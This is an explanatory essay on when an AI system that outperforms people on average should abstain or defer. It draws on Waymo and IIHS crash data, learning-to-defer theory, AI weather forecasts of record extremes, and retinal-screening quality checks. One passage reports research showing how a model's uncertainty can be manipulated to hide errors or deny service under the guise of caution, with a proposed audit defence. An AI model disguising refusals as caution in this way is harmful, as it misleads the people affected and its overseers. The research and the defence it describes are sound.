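# Whether an AI that is better on average should abstain where it is known to fail

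## What does "better on average" leave out?

An AI system can make fewer errors overall than the people it replaces and still fail repeatedly in particular conditions, such as flooded roads or low sun for a driving system, or one type of question for a language model. If someone can describe those conditions beforehand, it is reasonable to ask whether the system should abstain in them. *Abstention* means that the system does not act or answer in a given case. *Deferral* means that it also passes the case to a particular person or system. The *fallback* is what happens to the task after the system abstains. A person or another system may do it, or it may not get done.

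Driverless taxis are the best-measured example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state nevertheless barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 over "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Both can be true because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash.

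### How the comparison works

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, requires from companies running automated vehicles. The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles traveled for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis used. Waymo had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about three crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate over the same distance. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate was 0.67 and the human rate was 3.77, a reduction of 82%.

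Waymo adjusts the human crash rates by weighting each city's rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. For the any-injury figure, it also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Both adjustments seem reasonable, and without the second the injury reduction would still be roughly 74%. No adjustment covers freeways, which the benchmark excludes because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare, or snow, since Waymo's cities get no appreciable amount. Waymo also has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

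*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method and reached a similar result. The researchers read the narratives in federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of 736 crashes across all operators, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22%. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgments are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

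The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland, and they don't adjust for location within that region or for unreported human crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate either way, by 90% on its own numbers and by about 76% on theirs.

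The injury figures are also hard to compare because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across all operators. The share of crashes that injured someone was 28% for empty driverless cars, 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, and 66% for human-driven cars. Occupancy thus explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, but it does not explain why driverless cars crash less often.

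### What an average is made of

An overall crash rate $R$ is a weighted sum of the rates in separate conditions:

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of miles driven in condition $c$ and $r_c$ is the crash rate in that condition. A rare condition has little effect on the overall rate, even if its own crash rate is high. For example, Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 AM, when their crash rate is two to about six times the average. At four times the average, those hours would produce 6% of all crashes, and making them as safe as the rest of the day would lower the overall rate by only 4.6%.

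The same formula shows that a good average can include a very high rate in one condition. No term in the sum can be negative, so the rate in any one condition can be as high as $R/w_c$. Waymo's average is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. In a condition that made up 0.5% of its driving, the rate could be as high as 134 per million miles, about 35 times the human benchmark, and still be consistent with that average. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars have a weakness of that size, but we could not detect one from the average alone.

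Breaking down the average helps if the breakdown is of the right kind. When Waymo sorts its injury crashes by type, it counts 15 with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 predicted by the human benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's, which looks like a weak spot.

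Other people's driving probably explains most of the rear-end crashes involving automated cars. Teoh and colleagues separated crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% below, but this was based on so few crashes that there may be no true difference. Jang found a similar imbalance across operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, while the two were equally common for human drivers.

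A more basic problem with using crash types here is that they describe how an event ended. A taxi can decline to enter a flooded street because the flooding is visible beforehand, but "rear-end crash" doesn't describe a condition it could decline to drive in. A decision about abstention needs crash rates sorted by conditions people can observe beforehand, such as weather, light, road type or roadworks, and those rates are much scarcer. Crashes in the rain are easy to count, but a rate also requires the number of miles people drove in the rain, which usually nobody has.

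*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses hourly traffic volumes to build human benchmarks for different parts of the day and week. Waymo's fleet had lower rates of injury and airbag crashes in every window they examined. However, a matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang summarizes, found automated vehicles less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most scenarios but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data mix driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the figure does not apply to Waymo. Still, a window several hours long can combine dusk with daylight or full darkness, so Waymo's average for that window may hide a higher rate at dusk.

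### Three meanings of "fails"

Someone who says that a system fails in heavy rain may mean that it does worse there than its own average, falls below an acceptable standard, or does worse than the fallback would. These meanings are easy to confuse, and a system often fails in one sense but not another. Suppose a driving system averages one injury crash per million miles and a regulator will accept at most three. The figures below are invented.

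| Condition | System's rate | Fallback's rate | Worse than own average? | Below the standard? | Worse than the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets after midnight | 2 | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy rain | 5 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freeway roadworks | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quiet suburban morning | 0.8 | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |

Any system whose performance varies will do worse than its own average somewhere. Whether it does worse than average in a given condition can also change when its performance there does not. If engineers halve the crash rate on easy roads and change nothing else, the system's record in rain will look worse by comparison, even though driving in rain is as safe as before.

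A more serious omission is a standard for what counts as safe. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a system "safe", because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo likewise says its crash comparison does not establish what is safe enough, which it decides in a separate internal review before each release. It has also tested its system's collision avoidance against a stricter benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the developing conflict. A system that falls short of such a standard needs work, but in the heavy-rain row, taking it off the road would raise crashes from five to nine per million miles.

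Whether abstaining reduces harm depends only on how the system compares with the fallback in the same condition, because people usually still need to make the trip when the system is unavailable. The rider finds another car, drives, walks or stays at home, and any harm that follows comes from that fallback. The system's overall average and the regulator's limit don't affect the difference. Abstaining would therefore prevent crashes even in the last row of the table, on a road where nobody would call the system a failure.

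Published benchmarks only approximate the fallback. Waymo compares itself with all drivers in the area, but a person leaving a bar at 2 AM might otherwise take a human-driven cab or drive home drunk, and those carry very different risks. Waymo says no public data exist for calculating comparable crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. It also reports that across 50 large US urban areas, human drivers' fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Human drivers are therefore a safer fallback on freeways, where a system that is much safer than people in the city has less room to improve on them.

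### Averages earned in good conditions

If a system never operates in some condition, the weight $w_c$ is zero and that condition drops out of the sum. The average then places no limit on how badly the system would do there. Because of this selection effect, a record earned while avoiding bad conditions is weak evidence of how the system would perform in them.

The driverless record has several such gaps. None of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 mph, while about a fifth of the human crashes did. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Only two of Waymo's crashes happened on wet roads, which is too few to estimate a wet-road crash rate. The wet share was nearly as low for human drivers in these mostly dry cities, so the low count is not evidence that the cars avoided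 rain. David Harkey, the institute's president, accordingly called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

An operator that withdraws its cars from the conditions where they crash most will see its average improve. It may then be tempted to cite that improvement as a reason to return, even though the improvement came from staying away. Waymo and the IIHS researchers both leave freeways out of the human benchmark so that it covers the same roads as the cars' record. This makes the comparison fairer for surface streets, but the result still doesn't apply to freeways.

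Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. Waymo's cars drive disproportionately in dense districts and late at night, where and when people crash more. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the general population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that adjusted benchmark. The company puts the difference at 359 crashes, 189 of them between 8 PM and 4 AM. Keeping the cars off the road during those hours because crashes are more common then would have given up more than half of that benefit, if riders' other ways of travelling were about as risky as the benchmark.

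### Known regimes and scattered errors

A *failure regime* is a set of conditions, describable in advance, in which a system's errors are reproducibly more frequent or more severe. Reproducibility matters because anyone can describe a crash narrowly enough afterwards to make it look like its own category (this junction, a white truck, light drizzle). The test is whether errors keep occurring at a higher rate in new cases that fit the same description.

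Small samples make that hard to judge. Waymo gives the example of a school exam that 30% of a district's students fail. If 10 students in a class of 20 fail it, the class looks much worse than the district, but chance could account for the difference. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes. Dividing the data into smaller groups also adds false alarms. Nine crash types in each of five cities make 45 combinations, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would stand out by chance alone.

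Some errors belong to no known regime. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 cases, and nothing visible beforehand distinguishes those cases from the rest. The operator then has no basis for abstaining in some cases and not others, and can only run the system everywhere or nowhere. The right thing to compare with the fallback is therefore aggregate performance, the system's harm rate over all cases. When errors fall in a known regime, the operator can also withdraw the system there and keep running it elsewhere.

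The boundary between the two moves as evidence accumulates. A handful of crashes in the first ten million miles may look like bad luck, but after a hundred million miles it may turn out that most of them happened when the car was driving into a low sun. Even if the car's behavior hasn't changed, its operator can now say where the next such crash is likely to happen.

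## When does abstaining reduce total harm?

An operator that knows where the next failures are likely can estimate what would happen if the system stayed out of those conditions. For each condition $c$, let $a_c$ be the system's expected harm per case and $f_c$ the fallback's. Let $s_c$ be the cost of switching from one to the other, such as delay, or the extra mistakes a person makes when a task arrives without warning. All three need the same unit, for example crashes per 100,000 trips. If the system keeps running, condition $c$ adds $w_c a_c$ to total harm, where $w_c$ is again its share of cases. If the system abstains, condition $c$ adds $w_c(f_c + s_c)$. Abstaining therefore lowers the total when

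$$a_c > f_c + s_c$$

and the saving is $w_c(a_c - f_c - s_c)$. The condition's share of cases affects how large the saving is, but not whether there is one.

The harm from switching to the fallback can outweigh the benefit of abstaining. In the invented freeway-roadworks case above, the system had two injury crashes per million miles and the fallback had one. Abstaining there is no longer worthwhile if switching adds more than one injury crash per million miles.

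Sometimes nobody does the task, and then $f_c$ is the harm of leaving it undone. For example, a rider who stays home avoids the risk of a crash but misses a dialysis appointment, so someone has to decide how to weigh missed appointments against crashes. The rule also treats each condition separately, which is only approximately right. A person who takes over only in rare bad conditions may get out of practice, which raises $f_c$.

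### An example with fog

Suppose a driverless taxi fleet and human drivers have the following crash rates per 100,000 trips. All the figures are invented.

| | Share of trips | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 98% | 10 | 50 |
| Fog | 2% | 400 | 200 |

If the AI drives every trip, the overall rate is $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 400 = 17.8$. If people drive every trip, it is 53. The AI is about three times as safe on average, yet fog accounts for 8 of its 17.8 crashes. If people drive all the foggy trips and the AI drives the rest, the rate falls to 13.8.

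This assumes that people crash at their usual foggy-weather rate, which is reasonable for a driver who starts the trip at the wheel but less so for a passenger who has to take over at speed. If a rushed handover triples the human rate in fog to 600, the overall rate becomes 21.8, which is worse than never abstaining. If the handover doubles the human rate, deferring and never abstaining give the same overall rate.

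The operator also has to estimate these rates from its own records. Only 2,000 of every 100,000 trips are in fog, and on those we would expect eight crashes at the AI's rate and four at the human rate. A system that was no worse than people in fog would still have eight or more crashes about one time in twenty. So even after 100,000 trips, an operator could have only moderate evidence that its cars should stay out of fog.

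### A fixed price for abstaining

The theory of abstention began with a simpler problem that had no fallback. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may reject an item instead of labelling it. Suppose a wrong label causes a loss of 1 and a rejection always causes a loss of $d$. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability $p$, labelling the item has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting it is better whenever $1-p > d$. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarizes the result as a rule that the classifier should predict only if it is at least $1-d$ confident. If $d = 0.1$, for example, it should be at least 90% confident. When there are only two possible labels, the best guess is right at least half the time, so the classifier should never reject if $d > 0.5$.

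A fixed penalty for abstaining makes sense if every rejected item needs about the same work, such as a clerk typing in a character that a machine couldn't read, but it works badly for driving. Suppose the operator in the fog example assumes that every trip it hands over carries the average human risk of 53 crashes per 100,000. The operator would expect an overall rate of 10.9 after deferring in fog, but the true rate would be 13.8. It would also keep deferring if handovers were rushed and the true rate was 21.8. The estimate is wrong because fog makes driving harder for people too, and their average comes almost entirely from clear days.

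### Coverage and selective risk

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analyzed a related problem in 2010, in which the designer limits how often a system may abstain instead of putting a price on it. Two quantities describe how well the system does. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which it acts or answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate among only those cases. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the system acts on case $x$ and 0 when it abstains, and $\ell(x)$ is its loss on that case, then

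$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Lower coverage should reduce selective risk if the system skips the cases it is most likely to get wrong. A classifier that errs on 10% of cases would ideally skip exactly those and make no errors at 90% coverage. Real systems fall short of this, and Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, breaks the shortfall into five sources of error. One of them is poor ranking of cases by difficulty, which better calibration alone can't fix. A system is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. A system that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no indication of which cases to skip.

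For the question of total harm, selective risk has a more basic problem, which is that it leaves out the skipped cases. Total harm is

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times \text{harm per skipped case}$$

where the last term includes the cost of switching. In the fog example, withdrawing the AI from fog cuts its own crash rate from 17.8 to 10 per 100,000 trips. It does so whether the human takes over calmly and the overall rate falls to 13.8, or takes over in a rush and the overall rate rises to 21.8. An operator that published only its own cars' crash rate would report a 44% improvement either way.

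### Counting the fallback's errors

*Learning to defer* methods replace the fixed penalty for abstaining with the fallback's own error on each kind of case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model that can either predict or pass the case to an outside decision-maker. The older approach penalizes the model by the same amount each time it passes, while theirs penalizes it by the decision-maker's loss on that case. They prove that the fixed penalty is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss never varies.

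Suppose a model detects melanoma but is inaccurate on a form of the disease that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. It should also pass more cases to the doctor when they involve illnesses the doctor knows well, even if it is fairly confident. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, models trained to take the decision-maker's accuracy into account improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. The simulations don't show how well the method would work with real doctors or judges, whose decisions the researchers found hard to obtain and evaluate.

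Mozannar and Sontag show that when every error has the same cost, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right, on cases with the same visible features, as the system's best guess. A system that is 70% likely to be right should therefore answer if the expert would be right 65% of the time and defer if the expert would be right 80% of the time. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.1 would reject in both situations. Mozannar and Sontag also include a cost of consulting the expert that varies from case to case, which gives the inequality at the start of this section. In the 80% example, deferring would stop being worthwhile if that cost exceeded a tenth of the cost of an error.

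A fallback can also change what the system should learn. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case in which an expert labels the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. A line trained on everyone will probably fit neither group. Training the classifier together with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The combined system is better, but I expect a classifier trained this way to do worse on the larger group if the expert is unavailable.

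Often there are several possible fallbacks, and more information may improve their decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to cover both. For each expert, the system finds the most useful source of advice after subtracting its price, then picks the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fees. Suppose one expert errs on 15% of cases and another on 20%, but a test would cut the second expert's error rate to 8%. If testing 100 cases costs as much as 2 errors, the second expert is the better choice, because its errors and the test together are equivalent to 10 errors per 100 cases, compared with 15 for the first expert. An operator who judges a fallback by how it performs without advice could therefore reject deferral when it would be worthwhile.

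### When the system misjudges the conditions

The fog example has so far assumed that the operator always knows when it is foggy. Suppose instead that a detector recognizes 70% of foggy trips and sometimes mistakes clear weather for fog. Each false alarm hands a clear-weather trip from the AI to a person, even though the AI is five times as safe in clear weather. The table compares several policies using the same invented crash rates.

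| Policy | Trips the AI drives | AI's own crash rate | Overall crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives every trip | 100% | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Person drives every foggy trip | 98% | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| Same, with rushed handovers | 98% | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| Detector catches 70% of fog, no false alarms | 98.6% | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Same, with false alarms on 5% of clear trips | 93.7% | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| Same, with false alarms on 10% of clear trips | 88.8% | 12.6 | 18.9 |

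Deferring to a human stops reducing total crashes once false alarms exceed about 7% of clear trips. A correct alarm lowers the crash rate on that trip from 400 to 200 per 100,000, while a false alarm raises it from 10 to 50, so one correct alarm offsets five false ones. But clear trips are 49 times as common as foggy ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At the break-even point, the detector sends 1.4% of all trips to a human correctly and 7% by mistake.

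For a single trip, this means the car should hand over if the chance of fog is above one in six. The threshold is low because letting the AI drive in fog adds many more crashes than handing over in clear weather. It rises quickly if the handover itself adds risk. Suppose each handover raises the human crash rate by half in any weather. Per 100,000 trips, correct alarms then prevent only 100 crashes, and false alarms add 65. The car should now hand over only if the chance of fog is above 39%, and a detector that catches 70% of fog reduces total crashes only if it gives false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of clear trips.

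A missed foggy trip, by contrast, leaves the passenger no worse off than if the detector didn't exist. Making the detector more sensitive to catch the last few foggy trips may therefore do more harm than good, depending on how many extra false alarms it causes.

### Weather forecasts of record-breaking days

In weather forecasting, AI models now often beat physics-based models on average, but several studies have found them worse at forecasting extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

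The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, which is most or all of the period the AI models were trained on. They then counted the times in 2020 when the weather went beyond those records, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many of these, because each cell and time counts separately.

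Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind more accurately at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The AI models underestimated temperatures during heat records, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather in their training data.

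As in the fog example, the AI does well on average and the older method does better in rare cases. But a record-breaking day is an outcome, like a rear-end crash, so a forecaster can't know beforehand which days to switch to the physics-based model. The forecaster can only switch when some forecast points to a record, and some of those forecasts will be false alarms.

Scoring models only on days when records fell leaves out false alarms, so a model that predicted a record every day would never miss one. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues tried to address it by also comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases that both models had forecast as records, and HRES still performed better.

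*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both missed records and false alarms for 2022. The lead author of the original study is a co-author. HRES missed 47% of heat records, compared with 73% for Aurora, a newer AI model. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES therefore made 53 correct forecasts and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora made 27 correct forecasts and raised 11 false alarms. HRES caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, that threshold is about two.

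Those ratios seem low for a heatwave warning that could save lives, so a public health agency would probably do better with HRES than with Aurora. A business that loses money each time it prepares for heat that never comes might prefer Aurora. Whether the AI model should abstain therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is for the user, even when everyone agrees on the error rates. The calculation counts only whether a model forecast a record, not how far off the temperature was.

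Much of the difference comes from what the models are designed to forecast. Developers usually train such AI models to minimize average error, which pushes their forecasts toward the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 41°C and a 70% chance of reaching 37°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 38.2°C, so a model that forecasts the average will never predict a record on such a day. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Such a simulation would predict a record on about 30% of such days, often wrongly.

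An AI model may therefore have useful information about extremes that its single forecast doesn't show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities using the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and largely did so for record-breaking events too. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they used for testing, so a forecaster working in real time might gain less from it.

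### Newer models and a different result

Newer AI systems produce an *ensemble*, a set of dozens of forecasts for the same day that forecasters can use to estimate the probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, the two AI systems also scored 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble on the probability of a record, on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

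However, a standard statistical correction cut the share of records that the physics-based ensemble missed entirely to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI systems. Its probability forecasts remained worse than theirs. Weather services routinely correct their forecasts this way, so the corrected ensemble is closer to the real fallback than the raw one.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based system, also for 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. On wind, three of the four scored 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately lightweight model, scored 29% worse. At longer lead times, two of those three lost their advantage on wind speeds far beyond the record.

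The two studies give different impressions of how well WeatherNext 2 forecasts record days. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of its gain on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, because it gave less weight to records that didn't happen. When a record did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Wessel and colleagues, however, found it clearly better on those days.

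The results probably differ partly because the studies used different estimates of the actual temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both of the AI systems they tested. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In 2022, about 51% of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the operational analysis, and only 40% of those in the operational analysis were also records in ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI systems' advantage on records shrank and at some lead times reversed. When checked against weather stations, which are a more independent source, the AI systems missed 50–52% of records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

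Both studies cover a single year, and Wessel and colleagues looked only at temperature, but they are still good evidence against having current AI ensembles abstain whenever record heat seems likely. The case for relying on physics-based models is stronger for wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts from the older AI models, HRES still had smaller errors on wind records with every dataset they used, while the ranking on temperature depended on the dataset. Different models can fail in different conditions, so an operator that keeps an abstention rule after replacing its model may lose accuracy without any benefit.

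Unlike a taxi operator, a weather service can also run both systems on every case. A forecaster can check both forecasts and issue a warning if either shows a serious risk of record-breaking weather. Nobody has to take over in a hurry, so switching adds almost no harm. Wessel and colleagues note that forecasting centers are beginning to blend AI models with their existing ones.

The main expense is keeping the fallback available. An AI forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based one needs a supercomputer, so a weather service would save the most by shutting down the system it might need. Zhang and colleagues argue for continuing to fund and run both. That also gives researchers both forecasts for every day, including days with rare weather, so they can keep checking which system is better and where. By contrast, a taxi in fog has only one driver at a time,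 so its operator never finds out how the other driver would have done on the same trip.

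## How can a system recognise conditions in which it fails?

A taxi operator that decides to keep its cars out of fog needs the cars to detect fog. The operator can study crash reports for months before concluding that fog is a problem, but a car has to identify fog from its own sensors, early enough to respond. At 65 mph it travels 95 feet every second, so a warning just before an impact is of very little use.

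A developer can know that a system fails under certain conditions even if the system can't recognize those conditions while running. For example, a hospital may know that its software misreads X-rays from patients with a rare bone condition, but the software may have no way to identify those patients. Conversely, software may flag an image as unlike its training data when nobody has identified what made it unusual.

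### Rules on measurable conditions

The simplest approach is a rule based on something the system can measure. Low sun suits such a rule because software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location and compare it with the direction of the road. An operator might exclude any stretch of road where the sun would be within 20 degrees of straight ahead and less than 15 degrees above the horizon. The rule works even when glare has overwhelmed the cameras, because it doesn't depend on them. The car can also apply it before setting off and choose another route.

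A rule that excludes low sun would miss sunlight reflected from a glass building, and it would also exclude cloudy evenings with no glare. Rules cover only the conditions that someone has thought of and can measure. Flooding is harder to measure than low sun because the water's depth is hard to judge from its surface.

### Checks on the input

A system can also test whether its input is good enough to use. Software might measure an image's sharpness and brightness, or how much of the lens is dirty, and stop if any of these falls outside a set range. These checks detect when information is missing, but they can miss a defect that is small but badly placed, such as a patch of glare that covers 3% of the image and hides the car ahead.

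The best-known medical example is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, without a clinician reading the images. A clinic staff member photographs each eye, and the software checks the quality of the images before looking for disease. If the quality is too poor, the staff member retakes them, dilating the patient's pupils if necessary. A patient whose images still fail the check gets no result and needs to see an eye specialist.

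In the system's pivotal trial, reported in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading center. Of the 852 people whom the center fully graded, 33 (3.9%) got no result from the system. Among the rest, it detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. It therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease even though their images had passed the quality check, so a readable image doesn't guarantee a correct result.

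Ordinary clinics can have far more trouble with image quality. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a different retinopathy system, made by Google, in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months, partly because many of the rooms were too bright. Some patients then had to travel to another hospital.

Referral is also an unreliable fallback. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, every young person offered an AI eye exam at a diabetes appointment completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. Adults whose images had just failed a quality check might be more likely to go, but some would presumably remain unscreened. Abstaining still seems right when an image is unreadable, because a false all-clear could keep a patient from seeking care. But when an image is borderline, a strict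 quality check could leave more disease undetected than a lenient one.

### Why confidence can be high when the system is wrong

A *confidence threshold*, as in Chow's rule, needs no list of bad conditions and can catch any kind of ambiguous input, such as a blurred speed sign that could read 30 or 80. It misses cases where the system is confident but wrong.

Part of the problem is how classifiers calculate confidence. Many of them compute a score for each possible label and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, the probability of the first is

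$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. In a simple model, $z$ grows in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary between the labels. An input three times as far from the boundary can therefore raise the reported confidence from 88% to 99.8%, even if the model has never had a training example anywhere near it. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 when neither label is right.

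A system can also be highly confident because its input is missing the evidence of a problem. If glare washes out a stopped truck, the image may look like an empty road. The software may then report high confidence that the road is clear, which would be reasonable for most similar images.

Developers test confidence by comparing it with results on cases that they kept out of training. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, they can relabel that confidence as 80%. This is *recalibration*, and it corrects errors that are common enough to affect the average. A rare regime may not be. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on every image. It is right on 96% of ordinary images, which make up 98% of the total, and on 46% of images with glare, which make up the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is

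$$0.98 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.46 = 0.95$$

so it is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong more than half the time in glare. Developers could recalibrate it separately for glare, but the system would then need another way to recognize glare.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) found a milder version of this in software that sorted hospital stays into types of care. The software's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all stays, and by 7 points for stays with sparse data.

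Rabanser shows that people can also deliberately manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors, or to deny people service, while its accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could make its model report artificially low confidence for a group of applicants it doesn't want to serve, and describe the refusals as caution. To defend against this, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the lender is running the model it claims to run.

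### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted failures

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new case with the training data. In a common version, software converts every training image into a list of numbers that describe its main features. It does the same for each new image and measures how far its numbers are from those of the nearest training images. The system abstains if that distance exceeds a cutoff, which the developer might set so that the detector flags 5% of ordinary images.

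A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can catch a new camera fault or a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. It can miss conditions that are familiar but difficult. If thousands of training images contain glare, the detector will not flag a new image for having glare, however often the system gets such images wrong. It will also flag harmless novelties, such as a bus with an unusual paint job.

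Another method is to train several models on the same task and abstain when their answers differ. Models that start from different random settings tend to give similar answers where training data are plentiful and different answers where they are sparse. However, if all the models use the same camera, they may all classify a road as empty when glare has hidden a truck. Running several models also takes more computation. Rabanser's alternative, which takes less, is to save copies of a single model at different stages of its training and compare their answers.

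A developer can train a second model to predict when the first will fail. The second model learns from past cases marked as successes or failures, using only information that was available before each outcome. It may find combinations of conditions that no engineer would have thought to list, such as wet roads at dusk with oncoming headlights. But it needs many recorded failures, and it can't learn from failures that nobody noticed. It may also stop working when conditions change.

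### When abstaining on low confidence helps

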